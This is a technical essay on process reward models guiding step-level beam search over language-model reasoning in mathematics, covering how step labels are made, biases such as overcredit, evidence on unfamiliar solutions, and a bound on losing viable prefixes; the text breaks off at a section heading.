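# Exploration and exploitation in language-model tree search guided by a process reward model

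## How a process reward model guides a search over reasoning steps

A language model continues a text by repeatedly picking a likely next fragment. It can write out a solution to a mathematics problem one step at a time, and because it picks each fragment partly at random, a second run usually yields a different solution. This randomness allows a simple search in which a system samples many possible steps, scores them with a second model, and continues only from those that score well.

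The generator is the language model that proposes the steps. A prefix is the text from the problem statement up to some step. A process reward model, or PRM, takes in a prefix and returns a number, usually between 0 and 1, that scores the latest step. (The older outcome reward model learns only from whether finished solutions are right.) Many papers borrow their terms from reinforcement learning and call the generator the "policy" and the PRM the "verifier". According to *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide* (2026), the generator determines which steps come up as candidates, and the PRM determines how the search divides its computation among them. The search can therefore miss a good step either because the generator never proposes it or because the PRM scores it too low for the search to continue from it.

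### Where the scores come from

A PRM is itself usually a language model, retrained to output a score. The training data are solutions cut into steps, with a label on each step: 1 for good, 0 for bad. Training then adjusts the PRM to reduce a quantity called the cross-entropy loss, which Ke, Jiao and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Frontiers in LLM Reasoning*, define step by step. For a solution of $T$ steps it comes to

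$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big[c_t\log p_t + (1-c_t)\log(1-p_t)\Big]$$

where $c_t$ is the label of step $t$ and $p_t$ is the PRM's score for the prefix that ends there. A score of 0.9 adds about 0.11 to the sum if the label is 1, and about 2.30 if the label is 0, so confident mistakes are expensive. The loss covers only the solutions in the training set. On any other text, the score is an extrapolation.

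The labels can come from people. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) paid labellers to mark each step in solutions to competition problems as positive, negative or neutral. A positive step had to be correct, reasonable in context, easy to verify and a move toward the solution. A neutral step met every condition except the last, and anything else was negative. The dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. The researchers showed labellers the final answer but no reference solution, to avoid biasing them toward one particular path.

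Every solution in the data came from one generator, built on GPT-4. In the main phase, labellers stopped at the first negative step, so the data contain almost nothing about what follows an error. The team also preferred to show labellers wrong solutions that its current PRM had scored highly, reasonably expecting labels on these to be the most informative. Only 14.2% of the labelled solutions end in the correct answer.

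Human labels are expensive, so Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, labelled steps automatically. For each step, they had a language model finish the solution several times from that point and checked how many of these completions, called rollouts, reached the known answer. The soft label of a step is the fraction of rollouts that succeed, and the hard label is 1 if at least one succeeds and 0 otherwise. Three successes in eight rollouts give a soft label of 0.375 and a hard label of 1. With eight rollouts per step, the team labelled about 170,000 solutions to the grade-school problems of the GSM8K dataset and 270,000 to the harder, competition-level problems of MATH. They also labelled 160 steps by hand, and hard labels from four rollouts agreed with these 86% of the time.

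Some teams now get step labels by having a large language model judge each step. *LeanPRM* (2026) takes its labels from Lean, a program that checks formal proofs, and uses them to train a PRM that works on ordinary mathematical prose.

### Two things a score can mean

A score of 0.2 might mean that the latest step is probably wrong, or that the solution is unlikely to succeed from that point. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, reserve the term PRM for a model that judges whether the current step is correct, and call a model that predicts eventual success a value model. The two scores can easily differ. A solver can expand a bracket correctly but get an expression that doesn't help solve the problem, or make a mistake in line three and correct it in line five.

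Human labels mostly train a PRM to judge the step itself, and rollout labels train it to predict success, but the two kinds of judgment can overlap. In the labelling procedure of *AutoPRM* (2024), annotators considered both when they looked for the first "significant error", which meant either incorrect reasoning or a step that put the correct solution out of reach unless someone revised it. PRM800K's conditions that a step be "reasonable" and easy to verify also go beyond correctness, and a valid but surprising step might fail them.

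The labelling method affects what a PRM does well. Zhang and colleagues labelled the same 860,000 solutions twice, once using rollouts and once using a language model as judge. On ProcessBench, a test of finding the first wrong step in a solution, the PRM trained on the judge's labels scored 46.5 and the one trained on rollout labels scored 40.1. The rollout-trained PRM was slightly better at picking the best of eight finished solutions, scoring 65.9% against 65.3%. A third PRM, trained on the human labels of PRM800K, a smaller and different set of solutions, was the best of the three at finding errors (56.5) and the worst at picking solutions (64.9%).

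*Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi, 2025) defines the value of a prefix as 1 if any continuation leads to a correct, validly reasoned solution, and 0 otherwise. A prefix is viable if a correct answer can still be reached from it. *Know What You Don't Know* (Park, Greenewald and colleagues, 2025) instead defines a success probability, the chance that a particular language model, continuing from the prefix, gets the answer right. Rollouts estimate this probability, which can be far below 1 for an unusual approach even when the prefix is viable.

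Suppose the model that writes the rollouts can finish an elegant argument correctly only one time in twenty. The soft label will be around 0.05. The chance that all eight rollouts fail, which produces a hard label of 0, is $0.95^8$, or about 66%. So a correct beginning can get a low label because the model is bad at finishing it. This would teach a PRM to give unusual solutions low scores even if the training set contained plenty of them.

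### Best-of-N and step-level beam search

The simplest way to use a PRM is best-of-N. The generator writes $N$ complete solutions independently, the PRM scores each one, and the system returns the one with the highest score. Since a PRM scores every step, the system has to combine the step scores into a single score for each solution. Lightman and colleagues multiply them, Wang and colleagues take the lowest, and Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, use the score of the last step. The choice can matter because multiplication penalises long solutions whether or not they are right. Ten steps scored at 0.95 each give 0.60, and twenty give 0.36.

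In best-of-N the PRM has no influence on what the generator writes. Step-level beam search brings it in earlier. In the version that Park and colleagues describe, the search holds $K$ prefixes at a time and repeats the following cycle:

1. The generator writes $M$ different next steps for each of the $K$ prefixes, which makes $K \times M$ longer prefixes.
2. The PRM scores all of them.
3. The search keeps the $K$ highest scorers and deletes the rest.

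The cycle ends when the solutions are finished or reach a length limit. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) uses a typical recent setting, in which the search keeps four prefixes and extends each one 4, 8 or 12 times. With 12 extensions per prefix, the search deletes 44 of 48 candidates at every step and cannot recover them.

Searching with a process reward model (PRM) often improves accuracy. *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt* (2026) compared PRM scores with perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under the generator. Beam search on perplexity gave no benefit, but beam search on PRM scores, with four prefixes kept, raised accuracy from 42.3% to 51.2% for a Mistral model, from 59.2% to 65.4% for a Llama model and from 71.7% to 75.1% for a Qwen model. The gain depends on which PRM is used, however. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Can 1B LLM Surpass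 405B LLM?*, found that best-of-N usually beat step-by-step search with some PRMs and lost to it with others.

A small example shows how the search can go wrong. The scores are invented. The problem asks how many whole numbers from 1 to 100 are divisible by neither 2 nor 5, and the answer is 40. The search keeps two prefixes and extends each four times. After the first step it holds these two:

- Prefix A: "There are 50 multiples of 2 and 20 multiples of 5."
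- Prefix B: "Whether a number is divisible by 2 or 5 depends only on its last digit."

Both are correct. The generator now proposes eight next steps.

| Prefix | Proposed next step | Correct? | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | So 50 + 20 = 70 numbers are excluded. | No | 0.84 |
| A | Removing both groups leaves 100 − 70 = 30. | No | 0.79 |
| A | Some numbers belong to both groups. | Yes | 0.62 |
| A | The groups share 5 numbers, so 65 are excluded. | No | 0.35 |
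| B | The last digit must be 1, 3, 7 or 9. | Yes | 0.74 |
| B | Every ten numbers in a row contain each last digit once. | Yes | 0.66 |
| B | The last digit must be odd, so five digits are allowed. | No | 0.41 |
| B | Only 0 and 5 are ruled out, so eight digits are allowed. | No | 0.38 |

The search keeps the steps scored 0.84 and 0.79, which both count the multiples of 10 twice. It deletes the step scored 0.74, which was one line away from the correct answer of 40 (four allowed digits in each of ten blocks of ten). In the next round, all eight candidates continue from steps that contain the double count, so the search returns 30 unless one of them corrects it.

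The deleted step was the best of B's four extensions, but it scored lower than extensions of a different prefix. *Linking Process to Outcome* (2025) points out that beam search compares steps that share a prefix as well as entirely different lines of reasoning, and that a PRM can be good at ranking steps that share a prefix without scoring different lines of reasoning on a common scale. The search uses only the ranking, so it would make the same choices if the PRM scored every candidate 0.3 too low.

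The outcome alone also doesn't show which score was wrong. The last-digit step may have scored too low because it was unusual, or the double count may have scored too high because it looked routine. A search can also drop one approach and still solve the problem. If the step "Some numbers belong to both groups" had scored 0.80, the search would still have dropped the last-digit argument, but it could have reached 40 by ordinary counting.

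### Exploitation, exploration and coverage

A search exploits when it spends computation on the prefixes that score highest, and explores when it spends some on other prefixes in case the scores are wrong. Beam search as described above is nearly all exploitation. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) notes that it seeks only the highest reward and does nothing to keep its candidates diverse. In the example, exploration would have meant giving one of the two places to the step that scored 0.74.

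Snell and colleagues defend exploitation. They argue that the random elements of Monte Carlo tree search, which deliberately revisits less promising branches, mainly help a system learn what positions are worth. Once the process reward model is trained and frozen, they see little left to learn at test time. They are right that scoring the same prefix twice yields nothing new, but extending a low-scoring prefix gives the model more text to score, and a line of reasoning that looked odd after one step may look sound after three. Whether that is worth the computation depends on how often the early scores are wrong.

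Measuring the damage takes two numbers. Coverage, or pass@N, is the share of problems for which at least one of $N$ solutions is correct. Accuracy is the share for which the single returned answer is correct. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, estimate coverage at a smaller number $k$ from a larger pool. If $C$ of the $N$ solutions to a problem are correct, the chance that a random $k$ of them include a correct one is

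$$1 - \binom{N-C}{k}\Big/\binom{N}{k}$$

and the average over all problems is pass@k. With 5 correct solutions among 100, ten draws succeed about 42% of the time.

Coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct sampled answer, can be much higher than the accuracy of the answers selected. Brown and colleagues sampled solutions to MATH problems from a small Llama 3 model and found that coverage rose from 82.9% with 100 samples to 98.44% with 10,000. Over the same range, the accuracy of their best selection method rose only from 40.50% to 41.41%. The methods they tested, which included majority voting and reward models, usually failed to pick out a correct answer even when there was one. Cinquin and colleagues found a smaller gap with only eight samples and a newer PRM, reporting coverage of 79.8% and best-of-8 accuracy of 72.7%, averaged over 23 mathematical test sets. Coverage is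 a slightly generous ceiling because it counts correct answers reached by bad reasoning.

In best-of-N, a PRM can lower accuracy but never coverage (whether the set contains a correct solution), because the language model generates all $N$ solutions before the PRM scores any of them. In beam search, a PRM can lower both, because the final set will contain no correct solution if the search deletes every prefix that could lead to one. The PRM can also raise coverage by moving compute from prefixes that can't lead to a correct solution to those that can. A fair test therefore has to give both methods the same amount of compute.

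### The claim as four premises

The suspicion that limited training data steers the search toward familiar solutions breaks down into four premises:

1. The labelled solutions cover only some of the ways of solving a problem.
2. The PRM gives correct steps outside that range lower scores than it gives correct steps inside it.
3. The search discards prefixes that score low.
4. Unusual correct solutions are therefore lost.

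The labels' limited coverage is hard to dispute. As *LeanPRM* observes, both human and rollout labels have been based on model-written solutions, and PRM800K's solutions come from a single model. Ke and colleagues suggest that human labels avoid tying a PRM to one generator, but Snell and colleagues found that a PRM trained on PRM800K was easy to exploit when a PaLM 2 model wrote the solutions. They suspected the cause was the difference between that model's text and the GPT-4 text in PRM800K. Beam search discards low-scoring candidates by design.

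The argument depends mostly on the premise that a PRM gives lower scores to correct steps when they are unfamiliar. The conclusion needs evidence that the correct solutions the search discards are disproportionately unusual. Showing that the scores are unreliable is not enough, because a PRM that scored unfamiliar steps too high would pull the search toward unusual solutions, most of them wrong. Showing that the search discards correct prefixes is not enough either, since those prefixes might be ordinary.

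At least one example points the other way. Lightman and colleagues show a problem, simplifying $\tan 100^\circ + 4\sin 100^\circ$, that their generator solved in only 0.1% of attempts because the solution needs several identities in an order that is not obvious. The PRM ranked a correct solution first among 1,860 attempts, of which perhaps two were correct. However, they picked the example by hand, and the same generator had written the PRM's training data. A solution that the generator rarely produces can still resemble that data, and the premise about scores concerns only solutions that don't resemble it.

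## What limited training data does to the scores

A solution can be unusual in three ways. It is *unfamiliar* if it is unlike the PRM's training examples, which is what "out of distribution" means. It is *rare* if the generator seldom writes it. It is *distinct* if it differs from the other candidates in the search at that moment. Familiarity depends on the PRM's training data, rarity on the generator's probabilities, and distinctness on whichever candidates happen to be in the pool, so the three can come apart:

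| Case | Unfamiliar to the PRM? | Rare under the generator? | Distinct from the other candidates? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new generator solves a routine equation in its usual layout, which the PRM's training data lack | Yes | No | No |
| A generator finds the tangent solution once in a thousand attempts, and the PRM learned from that generator's text | Probably not | Yes | Yes |
| One of eight candidates uses similar triangles, a textbook method that the generator picks a third of the time | No | No | Yes |
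| The search has kept a single odd opening, and every candidate continues from it | Possibly | Yes | No |

The similar-triangles case is plausible. If the generator picks a method one time in three, there is about a 16% probability that exactly one of eight candidates will use it, so an ordinary method can look like an outlier by chance.

A solution may be unfamiliar to a process reward model because the problem, the generator's writing habits, the shape of the solution or the method is new. The suspicion that the model gives familiar paths higher scores is about methods, but most of the experiments vary something else.

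### Gaps in the labelled data

Some gaps in the training data come from how people label it. Labelling usually stops at the first error, as it did for PRM800K. *Beyond the First Error* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2025) points out that PRMs are therefore trained on few examples of a solver noticing a mistake and recovering. Newer models do this constantly in their long reasoning traces, where they try an approach, reconsider it and start again.

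Rollout labels also depend on the model that finishes the solutions. Yang and colleagues took 1,000 solutions from a fine-tuned Qwen model and labelled every step twice by the Math-Shepherd procedure, once with rollouts from the Qwen model and once with rollouts from a fine-tuned Llama model. The hard labels agreed on only 79% of the steps, and less often on longer solutions. This fits the earlier worry that an elegant beginning can get a label of 0 because the model can't finish it. But the Llama model was also a much weaker solver. With the same PRM choosing among 64 solutions, it reached 43.6% accuracy, compared with 76.0% for the Qwen model. Many of the disagreements may therefore be ordinary steps from which the Llama model failed to finish the solution correctly.

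Some kinds of reasoning may be underrepresented in the training data. *SOCRATIC-PRMBENCH* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tests models on 2,995 flawed solutions, sorted by the kind of reasoning in which the error occurs. Each model's score is the average of its F1 scores for recognising correct steps and for recognising wrong ones. Almost every model did worse on errors in restating the problem, breaking it into parts or gathering relevant facts than on errors in deduction, checking or combining results. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, a widely used PRM, scored close to 80 on errors in combining results and below 60 on errors in breaking a problem into parts.

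Li and colleagues attribute PRMs' poor scores on some reasoning patterns to training sets dominated by deduction, but they did not count the patterns in any training set. Their data suggest another explanation, that PRMs may be bad at early errors of any kind, because the patterns on which PRMs do badly are also the ones where the first error comes early. Its average position is step 1.5 for restating, 3.0 for breaking into parts and 3.1 for gathering facts, compared with 5.4 for deduction, 6.9 for checking and 7.2 for combining. In *PRMBENCH*, a larger test of the same sort, Song, Su and colleagues (2025) found that some PRMs detect errors better the later they occur.

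The labelled solutions clearly have gaps, but it is much less clear how well they cover different methods, because none of these researchers counted the methods in a training set.

### Text from a different generator

*Adaptive Uncertainty-Aware Tree Search for Robust Reasoning* (Song, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses the instability of a PRM's score to recognise unfamiliar steps. The reasoning is that many settings of the PRM's internal parameters would fit a limited training set about equally well. These settings must give similar scores on a prefix that resembles the training data, but they can disagree on one that doesn't.

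Write $h$ for the prefix, $D$ for the training data, $\phi$ for one setting of the parameters and $y$ for the outcome, 1 for good and 0 for bad. The total uncertainty then splits in two:

$$\mathrm{Var}(y\mid h,D)=\mathbb{E}_{\phi}\big[\mathrm{Var}(y\mid h,\phi)\big]+\mathrm{Var}_{\phi}\big(\mathbb{E}[y\mid h,\phi]\big)$$

The term $\mathbb{E}_{\phi}[\mathrm{Var}(y\mid h,\phi)]$ is the randomness that training cannot remove, since the same prefix can lead to a right or a wrong answer. The term $\mathrm{Var}_{\phi}(\mathbb{E}[y\mid h,\phi])$ measures how much the expected outcome varies across parameter settings, and it should grow as the prefix becomes less like the training data. The researchers estimate this second term with Monte Carlo dropout. They score the same prefix several times, each time switching off a small random share of the PRM's internal units, and take the variance of the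 scores.

They paired two PRMs (Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B) with two generators (LLemma-7B and Qwen-2.5-Instruct-7B) and ran beam search on 50 questions from MATH500, a 500-problem sample of the MATH dataset. The search kept four prefixes and produced eight final answers, and they averaged accuracy over ten runs. They report that the PRM's scores varied much more when the generator's text differed from the PRM's training data, and that search accuracy fell as this variance rose. Four pairs are weak evidence for such a relation. Search accuracy also depends on the quality of the generator, so only comparisons between PRMs on the same generator isolate the PRM's effect.

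The main example from Song, Ma and colleagues uses the Math-Shepherd PRM to score steps by the Qwen generator. A step with a calculation error scored 0.85, and a correct alternative scored 0.76. The variance was 0.032 for the wrong step and 0.001 for the correct one (standard deviations of about 0.18 and 0.03). They therefore call the wrong step out of distribution and the correct one in distribution. On that reading, the PRM scored the unfamiliar step higher, contrary to the claim about familiar paths.

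The labels "in" and "out of distribution" are inferences, though. Both steps came from the same generator, and the researchers did not compare either with the training data. The only evidence that the wrong step was unfamiliar is the variance of its score, which might also be high because the step is hard to judge.

The same paper has an example that does fit the claim. The problem is to find the smallest integer $x$ for which $(\sqrt{x}-1)/(x-2)$ is a real number. The generator wrote a correct step with unconventional phrasing, and the PRM gave it a low score with high variance. A beam search would probably have discarded the step. However, the researchers do not say that the method in the step was unusual.

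The two examples, one in each direction, suggest that unfamiliarity makes scores noisier. The paper's mathematical analysis also treats the score as the true value plus an error. Its guarantee for the proposed search, which adds a bonus for uncertainty, assumes that the errors average zero. If that were true, unfamiliar steps would score the same on average as familiar steps of equal quality, but their scores would vary more. A search that keeps only the top few candidates would then pick unfamiliar steps too often, because more of them would get top scores by chance.

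### Unfamiliar problems and early steps

Cinquin and colleagues looked at a different kind of unfamiliarity, that of the problem. They used one generator, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, with Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, whose training problems came from GSM8K and MATH. For solutions to these and 21 other sets of problems, they computed the correlation between the PRM's score and whether the final answer was right. When one of the two quantities takes only the values right and wrong, the correlation is

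$$r=\frac{m_1-m_0}{s}\sqrt{q(1-q)}$$

where $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the average scores of right and wrong solutions, $s$ is the standard deviation of all the scores and $q$ is the share of solutions that are right.

The correlation between score and correctness was about 0.5 near the end of a solution and about 0.37 ten steps before the end. If half the solutions are right, the average scores of right and wrong solutions are 1.0 standard deviations apart near the end and 0.74 apart ten steps before it. The scores of the two groups overlap a good deal at both points, and a search has to choose between right and wrong solutions at every step.

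The correlation would fall even for a perfect PRM, because the outcome is still open early in a solution. If the generator will succeed from some prefix 60% of the time, the ideal score is 0.6, but 40% of the solutions that follow will still be wrong. This is the chance element in the variance formula, and it does not depend on the amount of training data. The PRM may also be bad at assigning credit to intermediate steps, as the researchers suspect.

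The scores generally correlated less with the outcome on problems outside GSM8K and MATH, at most stages of a solution. There was no gap about 30 steps before the end, where the scores barely correlated with the outcome on any of the problems. The last step's score had a correlation of 0.560 on GSM8K and 0.708 on MATH, an average of 0.63. The unweighted average over the other 21 sets was 0.47, with correlations of 0.309 on AQUA and 0.137 on CARP_EN.

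Six of the 21 outside sets are exceptions, with a higher correlation than GSM8K, which was in the training data. They include SVAMP, at 0.700, and AIME24, a set of hard competition problems, at 0.623. SVAMP consists of elementary word problems much like those in GSM8K, so it resembles the training data even though it wasn't part of it. AIME24's correlation is harder to explain.

Some of the correlations may also be low because nearly all the solutions are right. Suppose a PRM's mean scores for right and wrong solutions differ by two within-group standard deviations. If half the solutions are right, the correlation is 0.71. If 98% are right, it is only 0.27, although the PRM separates them equally well. The generator solves about 98% of the problems in MAWPS, another set of simple word problems, so the correlation of 0.333 there is weak evidence of a bad PRM.

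Together, the figures suggest that scores become less reliable on unfamiliar problems, at least for this PRM. They don't show that the scores become too low, because a correlation also falls when wrong solutions score too high.

### Too harsh or too lenient?

Finding the direction of the PRM's errors requires counting false negatives and false positives separately. A false negative is a correct step that the PRM scores below some cut-off, and a false positive is a wrong step that it scores above the cut-off. The claim about familiar paths holds only if the PRM produces false negatives mainly on unfamiliar steps.

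Li and colleagues' benchmark and Song, Su and colleagues' PRMBench both report accuracy separately for correct and wrong steps. PRMBench has 6,216 problems and 83,456 labelled steps. To make it, Song, Su and colleagues mostly had GPT-4o insert errors into correct solutions from PRM800K. Li and colleagues also used GPT-4o to insert errors, but into new solutions from a fine-tuned Qwen model. The table gives the percentage of steps that each model classified correctly, with GPT-4o as a judge for comparison.

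| Model | Socratic-PRMBench, correct steps | Socratic-PRMBench, wrong steps | PRMBench, correct steps | PRMBench, wrong steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 90.8 | 42.9 | 95.4 | 30.6 |
| ReasonEval-7B | 87.3 | 35.7 | 95.5 | 21.2 |
| Math-Shepherd PRM | 73.3 | 56.0 | 51.5 | 61.1 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 22.7 | 93.0 | 88.5 | 42.7 |
| GPT-4o | 83.0 | 57.5 | 82.9 | 58.2 |

Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B and ReasonEval-7B are lenient on both tests, accepting well over half of the wrong steps. Skywork-PRM-7B looks extremely harsh on one test and lenient on the other. PRMBench's own figures for this model are also inconsistent. Its full results give 88.5% on correct steps and 42.7% on wrong ones, while a shorter table in the same paper gives 30.1% and 79.7%. In the breakdown by type of error, the figure for correct steps is 25% to 31% for some types and close to 88% for others, with nothing in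 between. This split seems more likely to come from two different cut-offs, or two versions of the scoring code, than from a real difference between types of error.

Beam search uses only the ranking of the scores, so it depends on how well they separate correct steps from wrong ones, not on how harsh the cut-off itself is. On Li and colleagues' figures, Skywork-PRM-7B accepts 22.7% of correct steps and 7.0% of wrong ones, a ratio of 3.2. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B accepts 90.8% and 57.1%, a ratio of 1.6. A step accepted by Skywork, the harsher PRM, is therefore more likely to be correct than one accepted by Qwen.

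A PRM's benchmark score is a poor guide to how well it selects solutions. The Math-Shepherd PRM had the lowest overall PRMBench score of any PRM tested, 47.0 against 65.5 for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B. Yet it was slightly better than the Qwen model at choosing the best of eight solutions to problems from MATH and OlympiadBench, averaging 74.3% against 73.4%.

A single PRM can also score a correct step too low and a wrong step too high within a few lines, even when both steps are ordinary. One PRMBench problem asks for the product of four factors, each 1 plus the cosine of a different odd multiple of $\pi/8$ below $\pi$. The solution correctly uses symmetry to rewrite the last two factors, and ReasonEval-7B scored this step 20.5 out of 100. Four steps later, the solution wrongly uses the formula for a sum of sines instead of one for a product, and ReasonEval-7B scored that step 73.6.

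### Overcredit bias

Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, argue that PRMs are normally lenient, which they call overcredit bias. They trace this bias to the training labels. In PRM800K, 73.1% of the step labels are "correct", although most of the solutions are wrong. A wrong solution usually starts with several correct steps, so it contributes more positive labels than negative ones. They argue that ordinary training on such data teaches a PRM to give high scores to any step that is fluent and locally plausible.

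*R-PRM* (2025) gives the example of a solution that has to check a series of numbers in order but skips 19 and goes straight to 23. Two strong PRMs scored the step after the omission 0.99 and 0.86. That step looked just like the steps around it, and a PRM could detect the mistake only by working out what should have come next.

Zhang and colleagues found that PRMs also tolerate wrong reasoning that arrives at the right answer. They warn that tuning a PRM only for best-of-N pushes it toward judging the final answer.

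Not every PRM is lenient. In the comparison by Agrawal and colleagues, GenPRM-7B accepted 52.25% of correct steps and rejected 73.92% of wrong ones. The benchmarks probably also exaggerate leniency. Li and colleagues kept only superficially plausible errors, and a generator's natural mistakes may be easier to spot.

Unfamiliar steps may not score low, because most steps in the training data are labelled correct. A PRM that had learned only the proportion of correct labels would minimise its cross-entropy loss by scoring every step at that proportion, 0.731. Suppose a trained PRM's scores drift toward this average on unfamiliar steps. A correct step that would have scored 0.95 in familiar form would drop to about 0.73, consistent with the premise. But a wrong step that would have scored 0.20 would also end up at about 0.73, and its rise would be more than twice as large as the correct step's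 drop. None of these papers shows that PRMs behave this way, but if they do, the premise could be true while the PRM still did more to promote bad unfamiliar steps than to suppress good ones.

Agrawal and colleagues consider false positives the more harmful error, and they prove a result about best-of-N in support. Suppose a fraction $p$ of the generator's solutions are right, and the PRM simply accepts or rejects each one. If it never rejects a right solution but accepts a fraction $\alpha$ of the wrong ones, then as $N$ grows the chance of returning a right solution approaches

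$$\frac{p}{p+(1-p)\alpha}$$

With $p=0.3$ and $\alpha=0.5$, the limit is 46%, however many solutions the generator writes. If the PRM instead accepts no wrong solutions but rejects a fraction $\beta$ of the right ones, the chance approaches 100% as the generator writes more solutions, so false negatives only increase the number of solutions needed. With $\beta=0.5$, sixteen solutions are enough for 93%.

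This argument is fair for random rejections, but the suspicion is that PRMs reject unfamiliar paths systematically. The proof requires $\beta$ to be below 1. If a PRM rejects *every* solution that uses a certain method, then $\beta$ is 1 for that method, and best-of-N would fail on any problem that only this method solves, however many samples it draws. The proof also assumes that the generator can keep producing new solutions, but a beam search doesn't recover a prefix it has deleted.

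The remedy that Agrawal and colleagues propose might even create a bias against unusual solutions. They train the PRM on pairs of steps that share a prefix, one good and one bad, and they produce many of the bad ones by taking a later step from the same solution and presenting it too early. Such a step may be true, but it counts as bad because it skips the work that should come before it. This method increases the number of training pairs from about 26,000 to about 220,000, so most of the pairs are of this type. A PRM trained on them might well give low scores to valid shortcuts.

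### The missing test

A direct test of the premise about scores would compare the scores of correct steps that use more and less familiar methods. None of the experiments described here makes that comparison, though a few come close.

PRMBench includes 165 problems with correct alternative solutions, which the reasoning model QwQ wrote and the researchers filtered. PRMs scored between 86.1 and 99.8 on these, which is evidence against the crudest version of the claim, that a PRM rejects anything but the standard solution. However, the test is easy to pass because every step is correct, so a PRM that accepts everything gets full marks. Several PRMs beat the human score of 96.2, and the top scorer, RLHFlow-PRM-Deepseek-8B, recognises only 13.0% of wrong steps elsewhere in the benchmark. The researchers also did not measure how familiar the alternative methods were, or whether a PRM ranked them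 below the standard solution. Ranking matters because a correct step that scores 0.80 passes the test, but a search would still favour one that scores 0.90.

The two benchmarks can be roughly compared. PRMBench draws its problems from MATH, which Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B trained on, while most of Li and colleagues' problems come from other sources. The PRM accepts 95.4% of the correct steps on PRMBench and 90.8% on the less familiar problems, as the premise predicts. But the rate for the Math-Shepherd PRM, whose training problems also came from GSM8K and MATH, rises from 51.5% to 73.3%. The benchmarks differ in too many other ways for either change to be strong evidence.

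Self-correction offers a better case, because here the unfamiliar feature is well defined. Yang and colleagues collected two sets of solutions that all end in the right answer. In one set every step is correct. In the other the solver makes a mistake and then repairs it. They measured how often three PRMs judged a solution to be correct:

| PRM | No errors | Errors later corrected |
|---|---|---|
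| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 98% | 88% |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 93% | 59% |
| Math-Shepherd PRM | 79% | 27% |

All three PRMs disfavour solutions that recover from a mistake, two of them heavily. Limited training data are a plausible cause, but the solutions in the second set do contain wrong steps, and a PRM should score those low if it works as its developers intended. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) attributes the problem to the rule that a solution is correct only if every step is correct. The rule works when reasoning proceeds directly to the answer, but fails when a later step can repair an earlier one. The paper suggests scoring only the steps that remain part of the argument after the solver has withdrawn the rest. The lower scores therefore reflect both an unfamiliar format and an unsuitable definition of correctness, and the experiment can't separate the two effects.

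Yang and colleagues also scored individual steps in 800 long solutions of this kind. The Math-Shepherd PRM accepted only 37.6% of the correct steps, and Skywork-PRM-7B only 35.1%. A PRM that the team trained on PRM800K accepted 96.3%, even though that dataset has almost nothing in this format, but more than a third of the steps it accepted were wrong. The team also trained a PRM on the Math-Shepherd data, and it accepted 99.4% of the correct steps. It and the published Math-Shepherd PRM were trained on the same kind of labels, yet they erred in opposite directions on the same unfamiliar text. Gaps in the training data evidently don't determine by themselves which way a PRM will err. The base model, the details of training and the cut-off must matter too.

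A proper test would use problems with at least two correct methods and count how often each method occurs in the PRM's training data. The same generator would write both solutions at similar length and in a similar style, and the PRM would score them at the same stage. The test would also need wrong steps in each method. If only the correct steps scored lower in the unfamiliar method, the premise would hold in the form on which the argument depends. If wrong steps scored lower too, the PRM would be scoring the method itself lower, whether or not the steps were correct. If wrong steps scored higher, the PRM would have lost its ability to distinguish correct steps from wrong ones in that method, and a search guided by it would accumulate wrong steps from the unfamiliar method.

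## How repeated selection turns small scoring errors into lost solutions

Beam search discards low-scoring prefixes, so the damage from scoring errors depends on how often a viable prefix scores too low to survive. This can happen often even if the PRM is right on average, because the highest of many imperfect scores tends to be too high, and a large group of wrong candidates is likely to include at least one that scores well by chance. Joo and Klabjan work out how likely this is in *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide*.

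### A lower bound on the loss

They write the PRM's score for a prefix $\tau$ at step $t$ as

$$\hat V(\tau)=V(\tau)+\beta_t(\tau)+\varepsilon_t(\tau)$$

where $V$ is the true value of the prefix, $\beta_t$ is a systematic error, or bias, and $\varepsilon_t$ is random noise. The noise follows a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with standard deviation $\sigma_t$, and each candidate gets its own independent draw. A PRM normally gives the same text the same score every time, so "noise" here means errors that vary from prefix to prefix without a pattern.

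A search that keeps only one prefix fails if some non-viable prefix outscores every viable one. This happens whenever every viable prefix scores below a given cutoff and at least one non-viable prefix scores above it. For any fixed cutoff, the probability of this event is therefore a lower bound on the probability that the search fails.

Let there be $N^\star$ viable and $N^-$ non-viable candidates, and call one standard deviation of the noise a noise unit. Let $\gamma$ be the largest advantage, in noise units, that any viable prefix has over any non-viable one before the noise. Put the cutoff $a$ noise units above the best viable prefix's noise-free score, and write $\Phi(x)$ for the probability that a Gaussian draw is less than $x$ standard deviations above its mean. Each viable prefix then stays below the cutoff with probability at least $\Phi(a)$. Each non-viable prefix clears it with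 probability at least $1-\Phi(a+\gamma)$. Because the draws are independent, the probabilities multiply:

$$P(\text{loss})\;\ge\;\Phi(a)^{N^\star}\Big[1-\Phi(a+\gamma)^{N^-}\Big]$$

This is the paper's Theorem 1. It holds for every $a$, so the best bound comes from the cutoff that makes the right-hand side largest.

### One viable prefix among eight

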